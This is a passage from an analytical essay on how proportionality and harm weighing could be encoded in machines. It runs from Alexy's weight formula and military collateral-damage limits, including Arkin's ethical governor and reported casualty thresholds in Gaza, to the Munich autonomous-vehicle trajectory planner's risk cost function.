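Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) built a software library for this kind of reasoning, described in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. It contains several ethical principles, including utilitarianism, double effect and one inspired by Pareto. The user first writes a *causal agency model* of the robot's possible actions and their consequences. The program then checks whether the logical formula for a principle holds in that model, so the user can easily compare principles on the same case. However, as *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out, a person has to build the causal model beforehand, and the robot cannot revise it when circumstances change.

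According to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), the double-effect principle in Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, tests proportionality by requiring the net balance of an action's consequences to be positive. Sam's guilt could no longer make the killing permissible, since an extra harm can only lower the net balance. But designers must then give every consequence a number, which takes more value judgements than the ONERA model, where they only have to put consequences in order.

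A more modest use of such logic is to check a system somebody else designed. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalises several versions of the doctrine and proposes using it either to build a system or as a layer to verify an existing one. Such a verifier could catch a plan that uses a harm as a means, provided the causal model is right. To check proportionality, it would still need someone to supply an ordering or numbers.

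### The weight formula

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, set out to answer critics such as the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that there are no rational standards for weighing rights and that judges therefore do it arbitrarily or by unreflective custom. His *weight formula* gives the weight of one principle, *i*, relative to a competing principle, *j*, in a particular case:

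Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ · Wᵢ · Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ · Wⱼ · Rⱼ)

Iᵢ is the intensity with which a measure interferes with principle *i*. Iⱼ is the intensity with which principle *j* would suffer if the state did not take the measure. Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the abstract weights of the two principles, meaning their importance independent of the case. For example, the right to life has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to act as one likes. Rᵢ and Rⱼ represent how reliable the factual assumptions are on each side.

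Intensity and abstract weight take the value 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. Reliability is 1 if an assumption is certain, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, principle *i* prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the measure is proportionate.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether the state could make tobacco producers print health warnings on their products. It regarded this duty as a light interference with the freedom to pursue a profession, while the health risks of smoking weigh heavily. If the abstract weights and reliabilities are equal, they cancel out and the result is 1/4, so the duty is clearly proportionate. Alexy would class a total ban on tobacco as a serious interference, which gives 4/4 = 1.

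A result of 1 is a tie, and Alexy found one in a libel case. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later edition, a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 Deutschmarks. The Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with freedom of expression. It considered the first insult at most a moderate violation of the officer's rights, because the magazine gave many people similar joke descriptions. The result is 4/2 = 2, so freedom of expression prevailed. The court considered the second insult humiliating and a serious violation. The result is 4/4 = 1, and the court let the award for that insult stand.

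Alexy holds that balancing does not determine a result in a tie. The state may adopt the measure or not, and courts should respect its choice. This is a sensible division of labour between judges and legislators, but a machine has to do something, so its designers would need a rule for ties. The rule would matter a good deal because three of the nine possible pairs of intensities are ties.

Alexy also works backwards from a verdict to the values it implies. The court upheld Germany's ban on cannabis although it considered the legislature's factual assumptions only "maintainable", which makes their reliability ½. Even if the danger to public health was serious, that side comes to 4 × ½ = 2. The court must therefore have regarded the ban as no more than a moderate interference with liberty, because a serious one would have put the result above 1. Used this way, the formula can show whether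 a court's judgements are consistent with each other, but not whether the verdict was right, because the verdict is used as a starting point.

Unlike the ONERA model, the formula accounts for doubtful facts. Suppose, with invented values, that the drone's designers rate the harm to the civilians as serious (4) and the abstract weight of life as high (4). They rate the possible damage to the factory as serious (4) but only plausible (½), because the launcher may never hit it. The results below are for pursuing the goal, so a number above 1 means the civilians prevail.

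| Harm to the civilians | Factory's abstract weight is 2 | Factory's abstract weight is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain (1) | 16/4 = 4 | 16/8 = 2 |
| Not evidently false (¼) | 4/4 = 1 | 4/8 = ½ |

If the harm is certain, the drone should protect the civilians whichever of the two weights the factory is given. If the harm is doubtful, the result depends on the factory's weight, and the highest weight would justify abandoning the civilians. The reliability factor resembles a probability but is much cruder, since ½ covers everything from barely plausible to nearly certain. A real attack would also fall under the law of armed conflict, which has its own rule of proportionality.

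### Necessity as a Pareto test

In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, Alexy treats necessity, the legal counterpart of subsidiarity, as a Pareto test and does not use the weight formula for it. A measure fails this test if another would serve the aim about equally well, interfere less with the right and make nothing else worse.

A machine can carry out this test on the ONERA lists of facts. Suppose the drone could also shoot the missile down from a distance, but would then lose its chance to destroy the launcher. The outcome would be the same as for interposing, except that the drone would be undamaged. A program could discard interposing given only which value of each fact is better, without comparing people with drones or factories. But it could not choose between shooting down the missile and pursuing the goal, because the people fare better under the first and the factory under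 the second.

Alexy concedes in a footnote that if the milder measure harms some third principle or goal, the Pareto test is no longer enough and balancing becomes necessary. For example, if the label on the puffed-rice sweets had required wasteful extra packaging, someone would have had to weigh the waste against the makers' freedom.

This happens more often as a harm model becomes more detailed. Suppose that two options differ on *n* attributes and that each option is equally likely to be the better one on each attribute, independently of the others. The probability that one option is better on all *n* is 2 × (½)ⁿ, which is 1 for a single attribute, ½ for two, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. Real attributes often vary together, as deaths and injuries do, so the Pareto test will settle more cases than it would if they were independent. Still, unless two options were exactly equal before,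 adding an attribute can remove a Pareto verdict but never create one. A designer who describes harm more fully will therefore need weights more often, even for subsidiarity.

### Objections to the weighing

The best-known objection is that the values are incommensurable: they have no common measure. The title *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* illustrates the problem. Alexy replies that judges don't have to compare an insult directly with a sum of money, because they can compare how important each is from the point of view of the constitution. In his view, what people call incommensurability is only disagreement about what the constitution requires.

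Alexy's reply is a good one for a court, which has to decide the case anyway and has a constitution to provide a shared point of view. It is weaker for a military system, which has no shared point of view unless somebody writes one. In the Dutch proposal, the legislature's ethical goal function would have to provide it. Steen and colleagues doubted that the safety of troops and the goodwill of local people have a common measure. Alexy's argument leaves that doubt in place but turns it into a question about who has the authority to rank the two.

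A second criticism concerns the scale. If only the intensities differ, any rising series of numbers gives the same winner as 1, 2 and 4. But when abstract weights are included, changing the numbers can change the result of the same case. For example, a moderate interference with a principle of moderate weight (2 × 2 = 4) ties with a serious interference with a principle of low weight (4 × 1 = 4). If "serious" is 3 instead of 4, the moderate interference prevails by 4 to 3. If "serious" is 5, the moderate interference loses by 4 to 5.

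Alexy prefers a doubling scale because he believes that the force of a right grows disproportionately as the interference gets worse. His example has nine steps, from 1 to 256. Life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street scores 256 on this scale, but only 8 if one numbers the steps from 1 to 9 and subtracts. The verdict is the same both ways, since 256 is above 1 and 8 is above 0. Between two principles, multiplying on a doubling scale always gives the same winner as counting steps and adding them. The scale does assume, however, that one step of intensity offsets exactly one step of abstract weight or of reliability. Alexy explicitly assumes that weight and intensity have equal impact, and designers who borrowed the formula would have to defend that assumption.

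Although his formula uses numbers, Alexy shares some of his critics' concerns about false precision. He thinks legal reasoning cannot work with a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and that even nine steps are not usable in every case. More than nine steps would produce labels such as "seriously slightly moderate", which nobody could understand or justify. For him, the numbers only illustrate judgements. The legal scholar Matthias Jestaedt objects that the formula does not explain how to identify or measure the weights. Alexy accepts this and replies that each number stands for a proposition, such as "this interference is serious", which people have to justify by argument. In one case, the Constitutional Court took ten pages to justify its assessment of intensity.

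A machine would keep only the number, without the ten pages. It would apply a rating that people had argued for in advance, for a class of situations, to a case that none of them had seen. The formula can still help designers by identifying the six judgements they have to make and justify themselves.

Other critics doubt that the formula restrains judges or even describes how they decide. *Robert Alexy's balancing* objects that judges' power to assign the weights cannot be controlled, and would rather limit judges through doctrine built on groups of similar cases. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's account of the German case law is only partly accurate and fits poorly where the court finds a statute unconstitutional. German practice is therefore weaker evidence for the formula than the tobacco and *Titanic* cases suggest.

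The formula can represent a hard constraint, since Alexy allows a principle to have infinite abstract weight, which nothing finite on the other side can outweigh. But if both principles have infinite weight, the quotient is undefined. The conflicting orders about an armed drone above a crowd would produce this result if designers treated both as absolute.

### Balancing in recent work on AI

Recent work applies these ideas mainly to legal reasoning and the regulation of AI, which differ from choosing a drone's next move. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) describes a legal AI system called Mecellem and cites Alexy in support of its own weighting equation. It adopts his idea that one must reconstruct the balance in each case.

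That idea is hard to reconcile with control exercised before a mission. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) distinguishes case-by-case balancing, which settles only the case at hand, from definitional balancing, which also provides a rule for when the same solution will be appropriate in future. Human-before-the-loop control has to rely on definitional balancing, because nobody will be able to redo the balancing when the missile arrives.

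The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) interprets this "combination" as a balancing analysis in the tradition of fundamental rights, and concludes that protecting rights and quantifying risk are compatible. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), which examined the draft Act, argues that courts and legislatures should normally do this balancing, and objects that a company assessing its own product weighs other people's rights against its own profits. The manufacturer of an autonomous system would have the same conflict of interest if it chose the intensities and abstract weights, even if it then applied Alexy's formula correctly.

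## Civilian harm in attacks: estimates, numerical limits and the ethical governor

The law of armed conflict has its own versions of proportionality and subsidiarity, and armed forces have attached numbers to them. The central text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Its proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

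Article 57 of the Protocol adds duties of precaution, which correspond to subsidiarity. Attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The rule on objectives resembles Alexy's necessity test, because it compares options that serve the aim about equally well. The rule on means is looser, because it depends on a judgement of what is feasible.

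The feasible precautions also depend on whether a soldier or a machine carries out the attack. In *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, the philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) points out that an autonomous weapon is expendable, so it could wait for the enemy to shoot first, or be sacrificed to spare civilians, which nobody could ask of a soldier. The same duty of precaution may therefore require more of a machine than of a person.

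The word "excessive" makes the proportionality rule more lenient than a plain comparison of harm and benefit. According to Zając, the drafters knew that nobody could weigh the two exactly, and legal scholars generally hold that close cases do not violate the rule. The statute of the International Criminal Court is more lenient still, because it criminalises only "clearly excessive" harm. The philosopher Adil Haque argues for the reverse as a matter of ethics: soldiers should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. A single number, *k*, can represent this disagreement:

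Attack only if h ≤ k·A

Here *h* is the expected harm to civilians and *A* is the anticipated advantage, in the same units. The value of *k* is 1 for an exact balance, above 1 for the legal rule and below 1 for Haque's rule. If *A* is 10, the limit is 20 units of harm with *k* = 2 and 5 units with *k* = ½, so an attack with an expected harm of 12 is allowed under the first limit but not the second. Even if designers and commanders agreed on every fact and on the value of the target, they would still have to choose *k*, which determines who bears the risk when there is doubt.

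### Which parts a machine can compute

Zając divides the judgement into three steps: estimating the collateral damage, assessing the military advantage and deciding whether the damage is excessive. A different person or program can carry out each step, and generals already rely on analysts to estimate the damage.

Collateral damage estimation predicts the incidental harm from using a particular weapon against a particular target at a given place and time. Armed forces have software for it, and Zając regards its basic form as physics rather than ethics. He also wants estimates to include indirect deaths. If an attack on a bridge damages the power station beside it, some people may die days later because their phones are dead and they can't call an ambulance. He proposes giving the machine a list of essential installations, with restrictions on attacking them or anything close by. Such a list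 imposes hard constraints instead of estimating indirect deaths, and it protects only the places that somebody thought to include.

Even the physical part involves value judgements. Someone has to decide whether to count injuries and lost homes as well as deaths, and whether to use the average prediction or the worst case. The TNO proposal also left the second choice open.

Military advantage is much harder to compute than civilian harm. Only ground gained and damage to the enemy's forces count towards it, but their value depends on the commander's plan. A tank may matter little until it blocks the road chosen for an offensive. Staff officers can often estimate how many people an attack will kill but seldom how many it will save, so harm and advantage can rarely be measured in the same unit. Soldiers in the middle of a battle have simpler reasons for destroying a tank: it might kill them,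 or it cost far more than the missile.

Zając discusses an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men. The captain tried other ways to drive the occupants out of a building, then fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and child were inside. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would accept roughly one enemy civilian death for each soldier saved. If the two men would otherwise have died, his rule would allow the captain's decision, but not if the building had held two mothers with two children each. Hurka adds that such comparisons cannot be precise. Zając goes further and says that we would probably think someone insane who accepted making seven families homeless to save one life but refused at eight. A program with a numerical limit has to make this kind of distinction, because it accepts harm up to the limit and refuses anything above it.

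Coarser categories do not avoid the problem. The legal scholar J. D. Wright proposed rating both damage and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. An attack with marginal advantage and substantial damage is clearly excessive, and the reverse is clearly proportionate, but people still have to argue about where "moderate" ends.

Zając concludes that no software without human-level intelligence can judge whether civilian harm is excessive. He thinks the useful question is whether people can make that judgement for the machine before the attack. This applies the human-before-the-loop approach to proportionality.

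### Three ways of judging in advance

His first option is to send autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or to forbid any attack that would cause them more than negligible harm. He argues that most naval and almost all aerial targets would qualify, along with some deserts, jungles and fortified zones. This replaces the weighing with a hard constraint, so nobody needs to state what a target is worth. However, the constraint is only as good as the system's ability to detect civilians. It can also lead to deaths when the weapon is protecting people, as in the TNO compound scenario, where ceasing fire left people exposed to the incoming drones. Zając treats the missed opportunities as a military loss and not an ethical one, which is plausible for an offensive but not when the weapon is defending people.

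In the second route, a commander judges one specific target and sets the most collateral damage she would accept for it. The machine then estimates the damage and attacks only if its estimate stays within the limit. Zając sees no moral difference between this and sending a pilot with the same instructions. He even expects the machine to have one advantage, because a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead may understate the likely damage.

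Such a judgement can go out of date. A railway link will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defence may lose its importance within an hour. The machine calls off the attack if more civilians arrive and the estimate rises above the limit, but it still attacks if the target has lost its military value, because neither the estimate nor the limit changes. Zając replies that a pilot beyond radio contact would also follow outdated orders. Such a pilot would miss news from headquarters, but might see for himself that the defenders had left.

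Zając's third route, the "price tag", extends this to whole classes of targets. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept to destroy, say, any enemy tank in one sector of the front. The machine could then attack tanks that nobody had identified beforehand. Zając argues that destroying a tank nearly always has some minimum value, because it weakens the enemy. The machine would not count any further advantage from the local situation, so it should be more cautious than a person.

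The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso objects that this trivialises proportionality by making it merely quantitative, and Louise Doswald-Beck holds that nobody can say a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając concedes that an exact figure is impossible, but argues that reasonable people would agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is nearly always excessive and that killing one usually is not. If they couldn't agree even on that, military lawyers would have nothing to apply. This is a good answer to the claim that numbers are meaningless, but it gives commanders little help in choosing a limit between 1 and 100.

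The minimum value may also be too high, because Zając admits that machines would probably fail to recognise some abandoned or broken-down vehicles. Suppose commanders would accept a harm of 4 to destroy a working tank, but one in four of the tanks the system attacks is a wreck with no military value. The expected advantage is then three quarters as large, so the limit should be 3. The right limit therefore depends on the machine's error rate, which the people setting the limit may not know.

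Zając compares price tags to the formulas that doctors and ethicists write for triage or vaccine distribution. The comparison shows that a formula written in advance can be humane. However, a vaccine formula is meant to benefit even the people it puts last, whereas a commander does not want an enemy tank destroyed for the benefit of the civilians near it. Those civilians also have no say in the price tag.

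### Arkin's ethical governor

A numerical limit also does not make the machine look for a less harmful way to attack. With a limit of 3, it could carry out an attack that would kill three people even if waiting ten minutes would reduce the number to zero. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already designed a system that combined a limit with a search for alternatives. His first report on it appeared in 2007. Its abstract, reproduced in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007), proposes both suppressing unethical behaviour and designing ethical constraints into the robot from the outset. The publisher of *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* quotes his hypothesis that robots can behave more ethically on the battlefield than humans currently can.

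Arkin named the ethical governor after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it works through a series of checks:

1. The system must have identified the target with sufficient certainty.
2. The attack must not break any prohibition in the laws of war or the rules of engagement.
3. A rule of engagement must oblige the system to attack. Permission alone is not enough.
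4. The governor must find a way of attacking whose expected harm is acceptable given the importance of the target.

If any check fails, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason. The prohibitions are hard constraints. Two people must approve any change to those that encode the laws of war, while the rules of engagement can vary between missions.

For the fourth check, Arkin's team rated the military necessity of each target from 1 to 5 and the collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. The governor allowed no damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The team invented these values for its demonstration, but they still show a danger of such tables. "High" has no upper limit, so once somebody rates a target at 5, the table no longer limits the damage and only the prohibitions still apply.

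The search for a less harmful means is also incomplete. The governor starts with the most effective means and looks for the least harmful way to use it. It evaluates a less effective means only if the first would break a prohibition or cause too much damage. Suppose means A has a 95% chance of success and an expected harm of 4, while B has a 90% chance and an expected harm of 1. If the table allows a harm of 4, the governor chooses A and never evaluates B. It would then accept 3 more units of expected harm for five more percentage points of success, though nobody had decided that this was a fair exchange. Comparing all the means before choosing would at least ensure that B was considered.

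The team tested the governor in computer simulations with a drone whose control program tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a way to attack that damaged neither building but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack because the table permitted low collateral damage for this target.

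These scenarios show that the program follows its rules. They do not test Arkin's hypothesis about robots and humans, because no human made the same decisions and the simulation supplied the facts. Arkin's team described accurate target identification, with a measure of the remaining uncertainty, as a major assumption of the work. A person or machine that mistakes mourners for soldiers can pass the first check with high confidence.

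### Casualty limits that change by order

Human commanders also work with numerical limits. A casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian casualties above which an officer of a given rank may not approve a strike alone. Analysts estimate the harm, and the cut-off determines who may approve the strike, but it does not test proportionality because it leaves out the value of the target. Killing 15 civilians to destroy a lorry could be excessive even with a limit of 20. A machine with the cut-off as its only test would treat every strike below the limit as permitted.

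Israel reportedly raised such limits at the start of the war in Gaza. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on military documents and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other sources. According to this account, officers in earlier operations approved most strikes only if they expected no civilian casualties. They sometimes accepted up to five and rarely ten or more. On 7 October 2023, hours into the Hamas attack on Israel, an order allowed mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, including strikes on low-ranking Hamas members.

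A second order the next day allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, a cap that 25 strikes at the full per-strike limit would reach. The army reportedly lifted this cap two days later. According to Country News, the high command also approved a few strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. Ynet reports that the army halved the limit for low-priority targets from November.

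The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirmed to the *Times* that its rules for approving strikes changed after 7 October, and said that its forces had consistently followed the law. It cited the scale of the attack, the use of civilians as human shields and the tunnels under Gaza. In an earlier statement to the *Guardian*, the IDF said that its procedures require it to assess advantage and collateral damage individually for each target, and that it does not carry out strikes when the expected damage is excessive. It was responding to reporting by +972 and Local Call, summarised by Fortune (2024), on Lavender, a system the army allegedly used to identify people to kill. The IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify such claims without access to the systems.

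The reported limits and the official statement can both be true. Officers could have assessed every target individually and still had authority to approve more harm than before. The reporting supports only the narrower claim that the limit rose at least fourfold within a day while the treaties stayed the same. A senior officer told the *Times* that the army believed Israel's existence was under threat. That may explain why commanders wanted more and faster strikes, but it is harder to see how it raised the "concrete and direct" advantage of killing one low-ranking fighter by the same factor.

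A limit in software would be just as easy to change unless the system made it harder. Arkin's two-person rule would have done little to stop a military command, and it covered the laws of war, not mission rules. In the TNO proposal, a legislature sets the ethical values, so a commander could not raise such a limit on his own. A legislature can also change those values in an emergency, but it would have to do so openly.

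Military sources described the daily cap as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, argued that officers might have read it as a quota. Limits per strike do not restrict the total, and a commander could also stay under them by dividing one attack that would endanger 60 people into three that endanger 20 each. Zając quotes the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which says that a coordinated attack "can only be judged in its entirety". A harm model that scores strikes one by one cannot assess the attack as a whole.

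All of these limits depend on the estimate of how many civilians are present. According to the investigation, the army often used a simple statistical model that inferred this number from phone activity across a wide area, whereas in earlier operations it had watched specific buildings. If the model predicts 10 civilians and 30 are present, a limit of 20 would allow the strike, and so would a stricter limit of 15.

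One case in the report also shows why subsidiarity is difficult to apply. In 2014, the army warned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior figure in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, before it bombed his house. Everyone got out, including him. In October 2023, it bombed a house he was visiting without any warning, and killed him and 20 members of his extended family. The first attack did far less harm but let the target escape, so the two were not equally effective. Deciding whether the army had to give a warning in 2023 therefore requires judging how much his death was worth.

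### How far experts agree on the number

If experts agreed on roughly how many civilian deaths a given target justifies, designers could encode their answer. The University of Haifa philosopher Daniel Statman, with Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, tested for such agreement in *Unreliable Protection* (2020). They asked legal and moral experts from 11 countries, military officers from two countries and laypeople to judge the proportionality of attacks on legitimate military targets that would kill civilians as a side effect. Statman told the Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University that the question is how to balance the value of the military action against civilian casualties.

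The researchers checked whether the experts' answers converged, whether they responded to factors that ought to matter and whether they resisted bias. Experts and officers, unlike laypeople, responded well to the relevant factors. But neither group's answers converged to a reasonable degree, and *Unreliable Protection* concludes that this casts doubt on the protection of civilians even when armies try to obey the rule. People can therefore agree on the shape of a harm model's function, in which a more valuable target justifies more harm, while disagreeing widely about its scale.

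Suppose five experts would accept 0, 2, 5, 20 and 60 civilian deaths for the same target. Their average is 17.4 and their median is 5, so using the average as the limit would permit an attack with 10 expected deaths, while using the median would forbid it. A rule that forbids only what all five experts reject would permit up to 60 deaths, which is close to the lenient reading of "excessive". A rule that permits only what all five accept would permit none, which is close to Haque's reading. The method of combining the answers therefore matters more than almost any single expert's opinion, and the answers themselves cannot determine which method to use.

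If the experts disagree because they value soldiers, civilians and military success differently, the average of their answers describes the group's opinion but is no more likely to be right. Averaging would be more reasonable if they were all estimating the same quantity and making random errors.

In a follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality* argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance, and suggests viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges the character of the person who acts. That would leave a programmer with nothing to encode, since a machine that compares two numbers has no character to judge. A less drastic response is to accept that the law permits a range of answers and that someone with authority has to choose one. The number in the machine would then be a policy that person is responsible for, and it would be wrong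 to present it as a discovery about ethics.

### Whether people must make the judgement

The disagreement among experts appears to weaken the case for leaving the judgement to people, since a program would at least apply the same standard every time. Before a UN conference in November 2026, the UN human rights office questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Zając argues that they can't, but he also says that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of the moves they prefer and to value their own troops above enemy civilians.

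Storing the estimate and the limit would also leave a better record, because investigators could see what the system predicted before anyone knew the outcome. Broude and Levy (2019) note that investigators may consider only the information available when the commander decided, and their experiment tests whether people who review attacks are susceptible to bias.

Speed is a better argument than consistency for letting a machine apply the limit, though, as it is for human-before-the-loop control in general. An army can get much of the same consistency by giving human officers a written limit, as the Israeli army reportedly did. Consistency can also make errors worse. If a hundred officers judge separately, some will accept too much harm and others too little, but a shared limit that is twice as high as it should be permits excessive harm in every attack that comes close to it. A person can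 also refuse to apply a limit that makes no sense in a particular case.

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for government experts to develop an international instrument within two years. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any of the 128 member states can block a decision, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening treaty negotiations but failed to win consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on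 Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity, since 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, A News reports. A weapon that used Zając's price tags for tanks and artillery would not fall under the proposed ban on targeting people. It would still have to be predictable, and a commander who sets a price tag for a class of targets does not know which of them the machine will find or who will be nearby.

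## Sharing risk among road users: the Munich trajectory planner

Cars also impose risks on people, usually in much smaller amounts and as a by-product of getting somewhere. A car that moves towards the centre line to give a cyclist more room reduces the danger to the cyclist and slightly increases it for oncoming drivers and its own passengers. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present open-source software from the Technical University of Munich that makes such trades explicitly. It chooses a trajectory, meaning a path together with the speed along it, in four steps:

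1. It generates many possible trajectories and calculates the risk that each would impose on every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a fixed limit, the *maximum acceptable risk*, falls to a lower level.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that contains any.
4. It selects the trajectory with the lowest cost, follows it for one time step and starts again.

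Arkin's governor stopped at the first means of attack that passed its checks. This planner compares all its options before choosing, which suits subsidiarity better, but it can only choose a safer trajectory if step 1 has generated it.

### Estimating the risk to each person

The risk to a person is the probability of a collision, *p*, multiplied by a severity estimate, *H*, which ranges from 0 for no injury to 1 for the greatest possible harm. The planner calculates *p* from a neural network's predictions of each road user's most likely path and how far they might stray from it. It ignores other sources of uncertainty, such as errors in detecting people.

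Geisslinger and colleagues call *H* alone their "harm model". It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a road user's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, converts this change into a severity:

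H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The term c_area depends on the area of impact. The researchers fitted the coefficients to US crash records, separately for vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The curve gives the probability of at least one injury of grade 3 or higher on a medical scale that goes up to 6.

The severity estimate excludes property damage, because Geisslinger and colleagues hold that preventing injury must clearly come first. It also excludes age, sex and quality of life. They decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury, but the formula treats the two alike because it doesn't distinguish among injuries of grade 3 and above. Two collisions that are equally likely to cause such an injury have the same *H*, even if one is much more likely to kill.

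*p* and *H* change along a trajectory. The planner keeps only the highest value of their product, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. A car that drives close beside a cyclist for five seconds can therefore get the same risk value as one that comes equally close for half a second.

### Four ways of counting risk

For a valid trajectory, the total cost is the sum of the costs for risk, mobility and comfort. This is where the planner deals with proportionality, since a large enough saving in time can outweigh a small additional risk to somebody. The risk cost combines four principles:

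J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

- *Total risk*: J_B is the sum of all the risks divided by the number of road users.
- *Equality*: J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users, over all possible pairs.
- *Worst harm*: J_M is the highest value of *H*, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It ignores probability.
- *Responsibility*: J_R is the sum of rᵢ·Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is the risk to person *i* and rᵢ, which is always below 1, is their share of responsibility for it.

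An invented example with only the first two terms shows how the weights work. Two trajectories distribute risk among three people as follows:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | J_B | J_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Trajectory 2 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0 |

The objective the planner minimizes is 0.02·w_B + 0.02·w_E for trajectory 1 and 0.024·w_B for trajectory 2. The first has the lower average risk, but the planner chooses the second once w_E exceeds 0.2·w_B. It then more than doubles the risk to two people to reduce the third person's by 40%.

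The equality term can also make the planner raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose one trajectory gives a motorist a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.04, while another gives them 0.03 and 0.04. If both weights are 1, the two terms add up to 0.025 + 0.03 = 0.055 for the first trajectory and 0.035 + 0.01 = 0.045 for the second. Other things being equal, the planner selects the second, which fails even Alexy's Pareto test. Designers can prevent this by keeping w_E below half of w_B, because raising the lowest risk then always increases the weighted sum of the two terms. With w_E between 0.2 and 0.5 times w_B, the planner would still select trajectory 2 in the first example. Geisslinger and colleagues state no such bound, and they gave all the principles equal weight in their tests.

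The worst-harm term goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off. Suppose one trajectory gives a pedestrian a one-in-a-million chance of a collision with severity 0.6, and another gives a one-in-ten chance of a collision with severity 0.5. If total risk and worst harm have equal weights and γ is 1, the planner chooses the second trajectory, because reducing the worst harm by 0.1 outweighs an additional risk of 0.05. If γ is 10, it chooses the first, so setting the exponent is a value judgement, just as setting the weights is.

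The responsibility term gives less weight to people who bring risk into traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues recognise three grounds for responsibility: breaking traffic rules, using a heavy motor vehicle, and having had more room to avoid the collision, like the driver behind in a rear-end crash. To detect rule-breaking, the planner calculates the area that a road user could legally reach. A collision outside that area counts as the road user's responsibility. The term is meant partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

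The preprint's formula for responsibility is also flawed, because J_B includes a division by the number of road users and J_R does not. With four road users, anyone whose rᵢ is above ¼ would count negatively in the combined term, so the planner could lower its cost function by endangering them. Geisslinger and colleagues say that using w_B for both terms prevents this, but this works only if J_R includes the same division.

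### When every option is too dangerous

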